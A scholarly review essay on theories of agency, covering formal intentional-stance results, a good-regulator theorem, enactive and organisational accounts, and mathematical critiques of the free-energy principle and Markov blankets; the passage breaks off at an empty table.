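Researchers often know how a system behaves without knowing its internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore consider only how a system would respond to each possible sequence of inputs. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and a goal. The goal is represented by a success signal that the system cannot see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

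Every system passes this test for some attribution. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. A stricter test would require the system's actual behaviour to be the only optimal one for the attributed goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues (2025) prove that a behaviour passes this stricter test if and only if it is deterministic. Random behaviour fails because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, which must all be optimal if the mixture is. Any deterministic behaviour passes because an observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

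A stone that never moves qualifies as an agent under the stricter test, since an observer can attribute to it the belief that moving would ruin everything. The animal that plans its search for fruit and picks the bush two times in three does not qualify. Someone who ties agency to planning would want nearly the opposite. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

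Limits on memory change the result, because random behaviour can then be uniquely optimal among the available strategies. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Always leaving the road means taking the wrong exit, and never leaving means missing both. A driver who leaves with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this old puzzle from decision theory, and suspect that such limits will help to explain why some attributions are more natural than others.

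The beliefs an observer can attribute to a system also depend on the goal the observer attributes to it. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once. It had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step, but it cannot tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would now bring a second success. If it failed, only action B would bring a first success. The system should therefore choose B. An observer who considers only its behaviour from then on can interpret it as believing that it failed, although the odds are nine to one that it succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering". The same behaviour fits ordinary Bayesian updating if the observer attributes a slightly different goal, under which success can happen only once.

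This framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does.

### Good regulators, old and new

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A model, in their sense, behaves like a simplified copy of what it regulates. Their proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it proves less than the title claims. Researchers in artificial life have also built many creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model.

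In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) base a new version of the theorem on beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent. They assume that time passes in steps, that nothing happens at random and that someone has already divided the world into an agent and an environment. The observer then chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of combinations, called a regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

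Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set contains every combination of temperature and heater state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The regulating set consists of four combinations, which follow one another in a cycle.

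| Heater now | Room now | Room one step later | Heater one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with each of its states. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs list possible temperatures without assigning them probabilities. With the heater on, a room at 19 or 20 will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief correctly includes 21. If it reads 20, the heater stays on and the belief is again "19 or 20", which is vaguer than the evidence warrants. The definition allows this because it lets an agent forget what it does not need.

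The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update in this way and imply that its goal is always met. The proof is short because, as with Friston's lemma about free energy, the result follows mostly from the definitions. That the thermostat and the room never leave the regulating set just means that the temperatures attributed to the thermostat's new state always include the one the room has reached.

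The result also covers agents that regulate themselves. If the good set specifies an animal's body temperature, the attributed beliefs still concern the animal's environment. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might be all the states in which a system still exists. Anything that reliably stays in existence could then be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. This is close to Hohwy's conclusion about self-evidencing, but the derivation doesn't use surprisal.

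This generality allows some of the models to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that its surroundings are in an acceptable condition. The thermostat alternates between two beliefs, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use the trivial models to account for creatures that seem to manage without a model, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always start by building one. They do not yet have a measure of how far a model is from being trivial. The theorem also does not show that a capable agent contains a detailed model of the world, but other theorems address that question.

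### What the free-energy account does differently

Both approaches assign each internal state a belief about the outside and treat changes of state as changes of belief. They differ in where the model comes from. Friston takes it from the actual system of thing and surroundings, so the thing cannot have the wrong model of the world it lives in. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor look only at how the machine responds to its inputs. They therefore need no steady state or Markov blanket, and they can describe a creature whose old inferences fail after it is moved to a new environment. However, they take for granted the division between a machine and its inputs, which the blanket was supposed to explain.

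Nobody has worked out the exact mathematical relationship between this view and the free-energy principle. Virgo and colleagues found something like an interpretation map in Friston's papers, but could not tell whether it obeys a consistency condition. They compared their work with versions of the principle that assume a steady state, but the later, path-based version also takes the belief from the actual system.

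According to McGregor and colleagues, work on the free-energy principle tends to look for a single privileged belief for each state, while they consider every belief that an observer could attribute to it. The interpretive view can therefore count Hohwy's system as mistaken when it responds "dog" to a sheep, but only under an interpretation that the observer chose. Hohwy wanted the standard for error to belong to the system itself.

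### The realist's reply

A realist can accept that many readings fit a system and still deny that its beliefs depend on the observer. No Beta reading fits the device that stores only h − t, and that is a fact about the device, whatever an observer wants to attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues agree, and follow Dennett in regarding the patterns that permit an interpretation as real properties of the system.

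The realist has more difficulty saying which of the remaining readings is correct. One option is to look beyond the system. Suppose a mint makes coins with every bias equally common, and builds counters to test them. Beta(h+1, t+1) then gives the right probabilities for these coins, unlike Beta(h+2, t+2). For an organism, natural selection might take the mint's place. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history could determine the correct reading in this way. They suggest that the free-energy principle may rest on a similar idea, that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. If so, two physically identical counters could have different beliefs because they came from different mints, and a biologist could know everything about how a bacterium works without knowing what it believes.

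The realist can also object that attributing beliefs seems to require an observer who already has some. If those beliefs depend on a further observer, the explanation never ends. The formal definitions avoid this regress because an interpretation map is a mathematical function that exists whether or not anyone adopts it. Virgo and colleagues suggest removing the observer by studying every possible boundary, goal and strategy at once. But without a way to rank the results, interpreting a doorstop as an agent would count for as much as interpreting a detective as one. They also mention a biological alternative of treating an organism's maintenance of its own metabolism as more fundamental than any other goal an observer might attribute to it.

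## The view that an agent must produce and maintain itself

According to the enactive approach in cognitive science and the closely related organisational approach in biology, an agent has to keep making and repairing its own parts. A bacterium, for example, eventually falls apart if it stops taking in food, whereas a doorstop lasts without doing anything. On both approaches, an agent has something at stake because it can fail to maintain itself, and this explains how it can have goals that do not depend on an observer.

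The enactive approach takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, 1991). Varela and Humberto Maturana had earlier proposed autopoiesis, or self-production, as the defining property of life. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes keeps regenerating itself and so sets itself apart from its surroundings. A cell's metabolism makes its membrane, for example, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) contrasts this with a crystal growing in a solution, which organises itself and lasts but doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it.

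Enactive writers call a network precarious if its processes would run down without one another. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", because an organism continues to exist only if it does what its survival requires. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the organism, whether or not anyone observes it.

Nave illustrates the point by comparing a bacterium with the control centre of the British electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and calls on reserves to keep the power lines at 400 kilovolts. It depends on the grid it controls, since a long blackout would exhaust its backup generators. But its chips and copper wires would survive, and it could resume work when the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane constantly degrade, and only the activity they make possible can replace them. Nave doubts that a bacterium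 can care about anything, but thinks it has something it could in principle learn to care about.

Dormant spores complicate this contrast because some bacteria can almost stop their metabolism for years and then restart it, much as the control centre can after a blackout. A defender of the view could say that a spore is not an agent until it germinates, or that it survives only because an active cell built it.

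### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), begin with the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They use this idea to derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every boundary depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its own processes determine what belongs to it.

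Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered testing for this by asking whether the system supplies the energy for a movement, but a gliding bird steers towards a target while the wind does most of the work. They also considered looking for statistical signs that the system influences its surroundings more than they influence it. That would struggle to separate someone diving off a cliff from someone falling off it, since gravity dominates both descents. The diver differs from the faller in what happened just before, when the diver's muscles changed the conditions of the interaction from standing on rock to free fall. In symbols,

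dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they influence each other. The equations for S and E are symmetric, but the equation for Δp breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes some of those conditions during an interval T.

Normativity means that the system regulates its interaction according to a standard it can fail to meet. For example, an animal can fail to find food. A planet's motion is not normative in this sense, because the planet cannot fail to obey gravity. The standard must also come from the system's own organisation, not from the purposes of a designer or observer. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

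| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

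Only the bacterium acts as an agent here. These judgments are about particular interactions, so the same kitten could be an agent when it crawls towards its mother. The bacterium would probably not count as a strange particle, but on this view it is a model case of agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. Every process in it depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The system also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. They conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk uses this generality in *I Act Therefore I Live* to ask whether groups, or people coupled to machines, can be agents.

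Nave thinks that mutual dependence between processes is too weak a requirement. Evaporation, rain and rivers sustain one another in the water cycle, yet few people now think the weather has intentions. The 2009 definition also requires adaptive regulation, so it might still exclude the water cycle. Nave prefers a stricter requirement, closure of constraints, which comes from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as an enzyme channels a reaction or a pipe channels water. Unlike a pipe, the constraints in an organism depend on the flows they channel, because those flows supply what the organism needs to rebuild them.

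### Stability and boundaries

The free-energy principle also starts from persistence, and some of its proponents present it as a mathematical version of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and colleagues counted more than two dozen articles that connect the principle with autopoiesis or enaction. In their view, most of these articles mistake a system's stability for self-production.

Nave traces the mistake to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who held that every machine "selects" a stable state as it goes to equilibrium. In his view, a pendulum that comes to rest after a push and an animal that adapts to a new environment both do this, and they differ only in complexity. Nave argues that if agency is just a return to probable states, then either every system is an agent or none is. She thinks defenders of the free-energy principle must either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or accept what she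 calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

This argument counts against the broad view, on which anything that persists gathers evidence for its own existence. It is weaker against those who say only systems that model the consequences of their actions are agents, because a pendulum has no such model. Nave's control centre is a better test of their view, because it forecasts demand and acts in advance, and more sophisticated software could let it compare possible futures. Someone who thinks the centre would still have no goals of its own must hold that agency requires more than planning.

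Di Paolo and colleagues also object that a cell makes its own membrane, whereas the mathematics assumes a Markov blanket. A cell also sets itself apart by internal means. Bacteria, for example, have a defence system called CRISPR that attacks the genetic material of invading viruses. Some influences, such as gravity and ionising radiation, bypass the surface and act directly on the interior. A cosmonaut's body becomes less dense in weightlessness without any sensory signal prompting the change. Di Paolo and colleagues regard this as a challenge rather than a refutation, because much depends on how one defines "internal" and "external". Other critics find technical faults in the blanket argument itself.

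### Organisms that change what they are

In a steady state, a fixed set of variables has an unchanging probability distribution. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that no such description keeps fitting a living thing. An infant who learns to walk acquires new kinds of movement as well as new positions, and a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly acquires wings. Even a brief adaptive act changes the conditions that would otherwise have led the organism towards death, so the old equations may no longer apply afterwards.

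A mathematician might reply that any changing condition can be treated as an extra variable, so that the laws of the enlarged system stay fixed. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that every constraint can be treated this way. Nave goes further and says that changes in what an organism can do are "unprestatable", meaning nobody could list the possibilities in advance. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain*, similarly hold that disorganisation in a living system makes unprestatable reorganisation possible.

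Showing that no fixed description exists is harder than showing that biologists lack one. In principle, the positions and velocities of every molecule in a region could describe both a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. But molecules constantly enter and leave the animal, so no fixed set of them could serve as its internal states. Variables such as wing angle or blood sugar still apply when the molecules are replaced, but the list of relevant variables changes as the animal develops. The free-energy account needs a description that stays fixed and also separates the organism from its surroundings, and it is difficult to find one that does both.

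Di Paolo and colleagues consider two ways to defend the claim that living systems are in a steady state. One is to treat a whole life as a single steady state, with metamorphosis as a transition within it, but then every activity would be statistically routine, which hardly fits someone learning to drive. The other is to divide life into a series of temporary steady states. The theory would then not explain what triggers the transitions between them or which norms govern those transitions, even though that is when adaptation happens.

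They do not claim to have proved that the approaches can never be combined, and they accept that free-energy models can be useful tools. They also say that the situation might change if the principle no longer required a steady state. The path-based version, which also appeared in 2022, removes that requirement but still uses a fixed set of variables and a flow that stays the same throughout the interval it describes, so their argument applies to it only in part.

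In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), a book-length extension of her criticism, Nave disputes the claim that a living system can survive only if it keeps showing the same most likely pattern of activity. She argues that this claim cannot explain organisms because they are inherently unstable as well as complex. An organism has to act even to keep the parts it acts with, whereas a machine can be stable before it does anything.

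### Anticipation in a self-producing system

A system could maintain itself without looking ahead, so some organisational theorists require more of an agent than self-maintenance. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish four conditions that other accounts often conflate.

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It regenerates the constraints that constitute it, using matter and energy from outside |
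| Goal-directedness | It maintains the organisation that keeps it viable |
| Agency | It changes its interaction with the environment in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | It rebuilds the variables, ways of measuring and acting, and norms that define its future viability |

López-Díaz and Gershenson derive these distinctions from a model of a cell that fabricates its own components and assembles them into a working whole. They delete relations from the model and compare the organisations that remain. The result is a partial ordering, in which some organisations contain others and some can't be compared. They stress that this ordering isn't a ladder of evolution.

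López-Díaz and Gershenson connect anticipation with time because the constraints in a cell act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. An enzyme may speed up a reaction within a fraction of a second and last for hours before it breaks down. The cell has to make replacements while it still has enough working enzymes to do so, so its present activity prepares for a later need. They call this organisation primitively anticipatory, and they think agency begins when such anticipation selectively guides the organism's interactions with its environment. It is less clear how much foresight this requires. Like the imaginary creature that slows its metabolism before nightfall, a cell that replaces its enzymes in time prepares for the future without comparing alternatives.

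López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets and active inference as derived modelling tools. A researcher would first establish which constraints a system regenerates and then use active inference to describe how it anticipates. The probabilities in such a description could change with the system's context, material and past interactions. In their view, free-energy minimisation cannot identify agents by itself, because pendulums, power grids and candles may all have probabilistic steady states.

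They make a similar complaint about theories of adaptive self-stabilisation, citing Barandiaran and colleagues as an example. That seems unfair to the 2009 definition, which requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation. A thermostat would not meet that requirement, because its parts don't run down when it stops regulating the temperature.

### Replies from defenders of the principle

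*The Markov blankets of life*, by Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, accepts that pendulums and organisms differ, and attributes the difference to how they minimise free energy. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain the distinction with two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each clock moves the beam slightly, which affects the other, and eventually the pendulums swing in sync. One can describe each clock as inferring the other's motion, but neither can choose a different way of interacting. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions by their expected free energy.

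This distinction answers the objection about pendulums by requiring planning. Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate adaptive active inference with a simulated bacterium that chooses between running forward and tumbling, according to how informative and how rewarding each is likely to be. The program has no metabolism and makes none of its own parts, so the distinction doesn't separate organisms from programs that plan.

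An ecological reading of the free-energy principle also brings the two approaches closer. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) separate the principle from Helmholtz's idea of unconscious inference. They describe an organism's internal dynamics as readiness for action, and its "model" of the environment as a set of skills for dealing with it. A climber's model of a rock face would then consist largely of being ready to reach for the right holds. Di Paolo and colleagues prefer this to describing the brain as drawing conclusions, but their objection about history still stands, because reinterpreting the model does not remove the assumption of a steady state.

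Kiverstein and colleagues answer that objection by arguing that an agent that explores must sometimes let its free energy rise. They expect its dynamics to be metastable, moving between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any of them. Such an agent could change with experience. They also regard the steady state and the Markov blanket as idealisations that a real system conforms to on average but can violate for a time.

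Metastability explains how a bacterium can switch between running and tumbling, which are both available to it from the start, but not how an infant acquires a new pattern. The appeal to idealisation is reasonable, since scientists routinely use approximations, but Di Paolo and colleagues had anticipated it. They replied that a theory of life should specify when its approximations hold and what happens when they fail. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary formal models have not yet been built.

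They also propose a way to describe self-production with blankets. Each process in an organism would have its own blanket, and its actions would make probable the sensory states that another process needs to continue. If the dependence ran both ways, the processes would sustain each other. In a commentary that they discuss, Nave had objected that one must already know how an organism is organised before one can draw its blankets. The proposal seems vulnerable to this objection because it begins with processes that someone has already identified.

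### What an artificial agent with its own needs would require

Kiverstein and colleagues ask how an engineer could build a system for which things matter. Such a system would need a precarious identity that its own activity sustains, and it would have to be able to regulate its interactions so that it keeps that identity. A robot that metabolised might qualify, but such robots have proved difficult to design. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that engineers could instead build robots that acquire habits.

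A habit such as drinking coffee every morning can sustain itself, because performing it strengthens the neural, muscular and environmental arrangements that support it. These arrangements weaken if the person stops. A robot with such habits could evaluate situations by whether they helped to sustain those habits. Its needs would not have to serve its survival, just as smoking persists as a habit although it damages the body.

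Kiverstein and colleagues concede that a simulation of such a system might be only a model of autonomy, just as a model of digestion doesn't digest anything. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi had already argued that a simulated agent's existence does not result from its own activity. They also argued that meaning can't affect behaviour in a fully deterministic simulation, so an artificial agent would need some indeterminacy in how it interacts with the world. Adding randomness to a program would be easy, but the program's existence still wouldn't depend on what it does.

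### Whether tendencies can supply norms

Defenders of the free-energy principle and their enactive critics often agree about what is good for an organism but disagree about what makes it good. Kiverstein and colleagues derive the standard from the states to which a system tends to return, and rising free energy can indicate that things are going badly. Enactive writers derive the standard from what the system's processes depend on.

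Suppose a mouse and a bottle of water in an incubator both stay near 37 degrees, and their temperatures follow the same bell curve. A fall to 36 degrees then adds the same amount of surprisal for both. But if both cool much further, the mouse dies, while the bottle can be warmed again without harm. The two distributions are identical, so they cannot explain why cooling is bad for the mouse and not for the bottle.

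A defender could include more variables, such as the mouse's heartbeat and the state of its enzymes. That would distinguish the mouse from the bottle, but a living mouse that can die is not in a strict steady state. If it has a 1 per cent chance of dying each week, the probability that it is still alive is about 37 per cent after 100 weeks and below 1 per cent after 500. The only distribution that never changes is the one in which the mouse is dead. The living mouse can be treated as approximately steady over a shorter period, but a model that omits death can't represent what the mouse has at stake.

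A tendency can also be harmful. An animal that carries a parasite for most of its life may reliably return to poor health. A defender of the principle can take the standard from healthy members of the species, but then needs a way to tell which members are healthy. This problem would remain even if probabilities could replace preferences in choosing actions.

One difficulty for the organisational view is that precariousness alone doesn't create a norm. A candle flame produces the heat that vaporises its fuel, and it goes out if this process stops, yet hardly anyone thinks that going out is bad for the flame. An enactive theorist can answer that the flame does not regulate its interaction with the environment, or that it did not make its own wick. The Pacific salmon is a harder problem. It swims upstream, spawns and dies, which looks like a success even though it ends the processes that constitute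 the fish. To count this behaviour as a success, an organisational theorist would have to look beyond the individual to its lineage, much as the defender of the free-energy principle looks to the species to decide what counts as health.

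## Does a boundary guarantee inference?

Friston's derivation starts with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, and concludes that the inside looks as if it draws inferences about the outside. It requires that the inside and outside be independent given the blanket, and that each internal state correspond to a belief. Critics have found gaps at every step. Proponents have closed some of them, usually by narrowing the claim or by redefining the blanket or the belief.

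### The original lemma

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the argument of Friston's 2013 paper step by step. They noticed that his papers define a Markov blanket in two ways. The 2013 paper requires that the inside and the outside not directly influence each other. Later papers require that the two be independent given the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other, although Friston had presented the second as a consequence of the first.

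One of their examples has a single variable of each kind, and every influence that the blanket allows has a strength of −2/3. The internal and external variables never affect each other directly. Yet they have a correlation of about 0.15 even when both blanket variables are known, because the blanket's present state does not reveal its past states, which affected both sides. In another example, the internal and external variables do influence each other directly, but the effects happen to cancel and leave them independent.

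The 2013 paper also contained an early version of the free energy lemma. It stated that there is always a belief about the outside, depending only on the internal state, for which the internal and active states both descend on free energy. Biehl and colleagues refute this with a system in which an active variable, a, pushes an external variable, η:

dη/dt = −η + a/2 + ω_η

da/dt = −a + ω_a

The internal and sensory variables fluctuate on their own, without affecting anything. This system satisfies both definitions of a blanket. At its steady state, the exact posterior for η is a normal distribution with mean a/4 and variance 17/16. But the belief can depend only on the internal variable, which carries no information about a. If the belief has the same variance and a mean of 0, descent on free energy would return a to zero at a rate of 18a/17, while the true rate is a. A belief with any other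 mean gives the right rate at only one value of a.

In another example the equations do hold, even though the belief never changes and can be arbitrarily wrong. The four variables form a chain, with the external variable next to the sensory one, and the posterior for the external variable has mean s/2 and variance 1. A belief with a fixed mean of 0 satisfies the lemma because its distance from the posterior depends only on s, so that distance doesn't affect the gradient of free energy with respect to the internal and active variables. When s is 10, the posterior mean is 5 and the belief is 12.5 nats from the posterior.

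Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an early version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept that the two conditions are independent and that the early papers did not say so. They explain that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, and that both would hold if no circulation linked the internal and active states with the sensory and external ones.

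Their reply also ties the belief to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, rather than to the system's actual internal state. A theorist can then stipulate that the belief is the exact posterior, which makes the gap zero but leaves the form of the belief unspecified, or choose a convenient form, such as a bell curve, and accept a gap. A constant gap would not matter, since it would not alter the slope of free energy, but Friston and colleagues grant that nothing guarantees the gap is constant. They conclude that the principle claims only that one can read systems' behaviour as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that systems minimise variational free energy.

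Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples do not affect this version, but they regard it as a different theory. In the hypothetical cell from earlier, a receptor activity of 10 goes with a most likely enzyme level of 20 and a sugar concentration of 8. If the enzyme is actually at 24 on one occasion, the belief is still 8, because it corresponds to the most likely level and not the actual one. Anyone who knows the receptor activity can work out the belief without measuring the enzyme, so it is unclear why the interior, rather than the membrane, should be said to encode it.

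Friston and colleagues answer that neuroscientists routinely average many responses to the same stimulus before interpreting them. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a type of response represents, but an animal has to act on the response it has on a particular occasion.

### Independence at a steady state

How often does a boundary produce independence? Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems, in which each influence is proportional to the variable that exerts it. If the influences are weak, the dependence that remains between inside and outside is approximately

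H_ημ ≈ −¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

Here C_ηs is the strength of the sensory variable's effect on the external one, and the other terms are defined likewise. Each variable would return to its average at a rate of 1 if left alone, and noise of unit strength acts on it. H_ημ is zero only when inside and outside are independent. If all four strengths are 0.1, the remaining correlation is about 0.005, and it grows with the square of the strengths. Weakly coupled systems therefore come close to having a blanket, but exact independence requires the terms to cancel or the influences to follow a special pattern, such as a one-way loop.

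The restrictions on circulation are harder to meet. In their strictest form, they require each part of the system to affect its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour affects it. Aguilera and colleagues object that this would rule out the asymmetries that organisms use to keep their insides different from their surroundings and to regulate what passes between the two. Biehl and colleagues add that a similar restriction in some later papers prevents sensory states from acting directly on the interior, which makes it odd to call them sensory.

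Aguilera and colleagues also dispute a later step, which treats the average flow as if it were the change in the most likely state. The two can differ. A pendulum passes through the bottom of its swing as often to the left as to the right, so its average velocity there is zero, even though it moves fastest at that point. Averaging over every time a blanket is in a given state similarly discards the history that determines what happens next. In the weakly coupled systems that met the strict restriction, the average flow of the external states was zero to a first approximation, while the most likely external state kept changing.

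Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge the ambiguity in earlier papers, but think Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret how surprisal and free energy behave near their minima. Friston's position, that the inference appears only on average, avoids the false equation, but Aguilera and colleagues think it makes the principle largely uninformative about individual systems. They point out that a population of organisms might maximise its fitness on average, but a biologist could infer very little from this about what any one organism will do next.

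Friston had also objected that living things are neither linear nor in equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, therefore tested two nonlinear systems. One was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had found a blanket in a simplified version that approximated the probabilities with bell curves. In ten million simulated trajectories of the original equations, the inside and the outside remained dependent on each other given the blanket. When they removed the link, the measured dependence fell almost to zero, as expected.

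Their other test used a network of six switches, each either up or down, for which they could calculate the probabilities exactly. When every switch influenced its neighbours as much as they influenced it, the network settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. When the influences were unequal, it stayed out of equilibrium. Across 10,000 random networks, the dependence between internal and external states, given the blanket, tended to increase with the distance from equilibrium. This is awkward for a theory of living things, because they stay far from equilibrium.

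Both systems had only six variables, and defenders of the principle expect blankets in much larger ones. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive an exact condition for systems whose steady state is a bell curve in many dimensions. If circulation respects the restriction that Friston and colleagues proposed, the inside and the outside are independent exactly when

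Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Q_ηs describes the circulation between external and sensory variables, and H_sμ describes the statistical dependence between sensory and internal ones. Their product must be zero for a given external and internal variable if no sensory variable is linked to both.

Suppose each external variable and each internal variable is linked to three sensory variables chosen at random. If there are 10 sensory variables, a given external variable and a given internal variable have a 29 per cent chance of sharing none. With 1,000 sensory variables, the chance is 99 per cent. This is why Heins and Da Costa expect blankets to become more common as systems grow, provided that each variable interacts with only a few others.

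According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), Dalton Sakthivadivel proved that many sparsely coupled systems have a blanket with probability one if they are large enough. He calls these "weak" Markov blankets, and defenders can use them to argue that approximate independence is enough. According to the same paper, blankets are rare only in small systems like those of Aguilera and colleagues.

The example with random links supports the weak claim better than the exact claim. A thousand external and a thousand internal variables form a million pairs, and about 9,000 of those pairs would share a sensory variable. Links in a real cell are also far from random, because molecules on either side of the same patch of membrane are likely to interact with the same receptors. Heins and Da Costa say researchers still need to test whether realistic systems satisfy their assumptions.

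### Independence of whole histories

The path-based version of the principle removes the main source of this problem. At a steady state, dependence between inside and outside can remain because the blanket's present state does not reveal its past, but the blanket's path includes that past. Beck and Ramstead, who defend the principle, therefore say in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) that blankets of paths follow from the absence of direct influence, and concede that the same systems do not generally have blankets at steady state. But the result for paths concerns whole histories, so someone who knows only the present state of a membrane may still learn about the surroundings by looking inside the cell.

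Independence is not enough for beliefs, which also require different blanket paths to correspond to different internal paths. The path paper only conjectures that this holds for nonlinear systems.

When Aguilera and colleagues examined the corresponding question for the states of linear systems, their results favoured the principle. The most likely internal and external states correspond to each other in a wide range of systems, as long as the inside and the outside each have at least as many variables as the blanket and certain matrices have inverses.

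But they also found that this correspondence doesn't depend on having a blanket. For example, for every outdoor temperature there is a most likely number of ice creams sold and a most likely number of people swimming. One could estimate either number from the other, whether or not they are independent given the temperature, but nobody would say that ice cream sales infer the number of swimmers. The belief an observer can read from an interior therefore reflects a kind of correlation that is common in nature, and calling it a belief requires a further reason.

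### Boundaries in models and in the world

Other critics accept the mathematics but question what it describes. In the earlier wet-pavement example, the Markov blanket of "rain" included the lawn sprinkler, but the sprinkler is not part of the surface of the rain. If the modeller adds thunder as a possible effect of rain, thunder joins the blanket too. Blankets of this kind, which Pearl defined, depend on the variables in a model. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that writers on the free-energy principle confuse them with physical boundaries, through which one part of the world acts on another. A physical boundary has to satisfy conditions on influence as well as probability, and finding a blanket in a model doesn't show that those conditions hold.

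Vicente Raja and colleagues make a related charge in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). A theorist who is free to draw a blanket around any system after studying it can then redescribe whatever the system does as inference, and it is hard to see what could count against the redescription.

Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They write that a Markov blanket only indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts. They also think the definition is too broad to identify things, since every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. They propose adding a rule for choosing among blankets. One could also fix a boundary in advance and check whether it makes the inside and the outside independent.

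### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, carried out such a check on a simulation of two diffusing chemicals. One chemical, the activator, consumes the other, the substrate, to make more of itself. Under suitable conditions, the activator forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Friston expected to find blankets in systems like this one, where the chemicals interact only over short distances.

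Pearson described the inside of a spot by the average concentration of activator in its core, and the outside by the average in a surrounding ring. For the blanket he used flux, the net flow of each chemical across the boundary. In 96,315 observations of spots from one long run, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.24, and it shrank to −0.19 when he took flux into account. Across this run and three sets of separate runs, accounting for flux removed 38 to 40 per cent of the variance that inside and outside shared, whereas accounting for a blanket should remove almost all of it.

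Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent.

| What one takes into account | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
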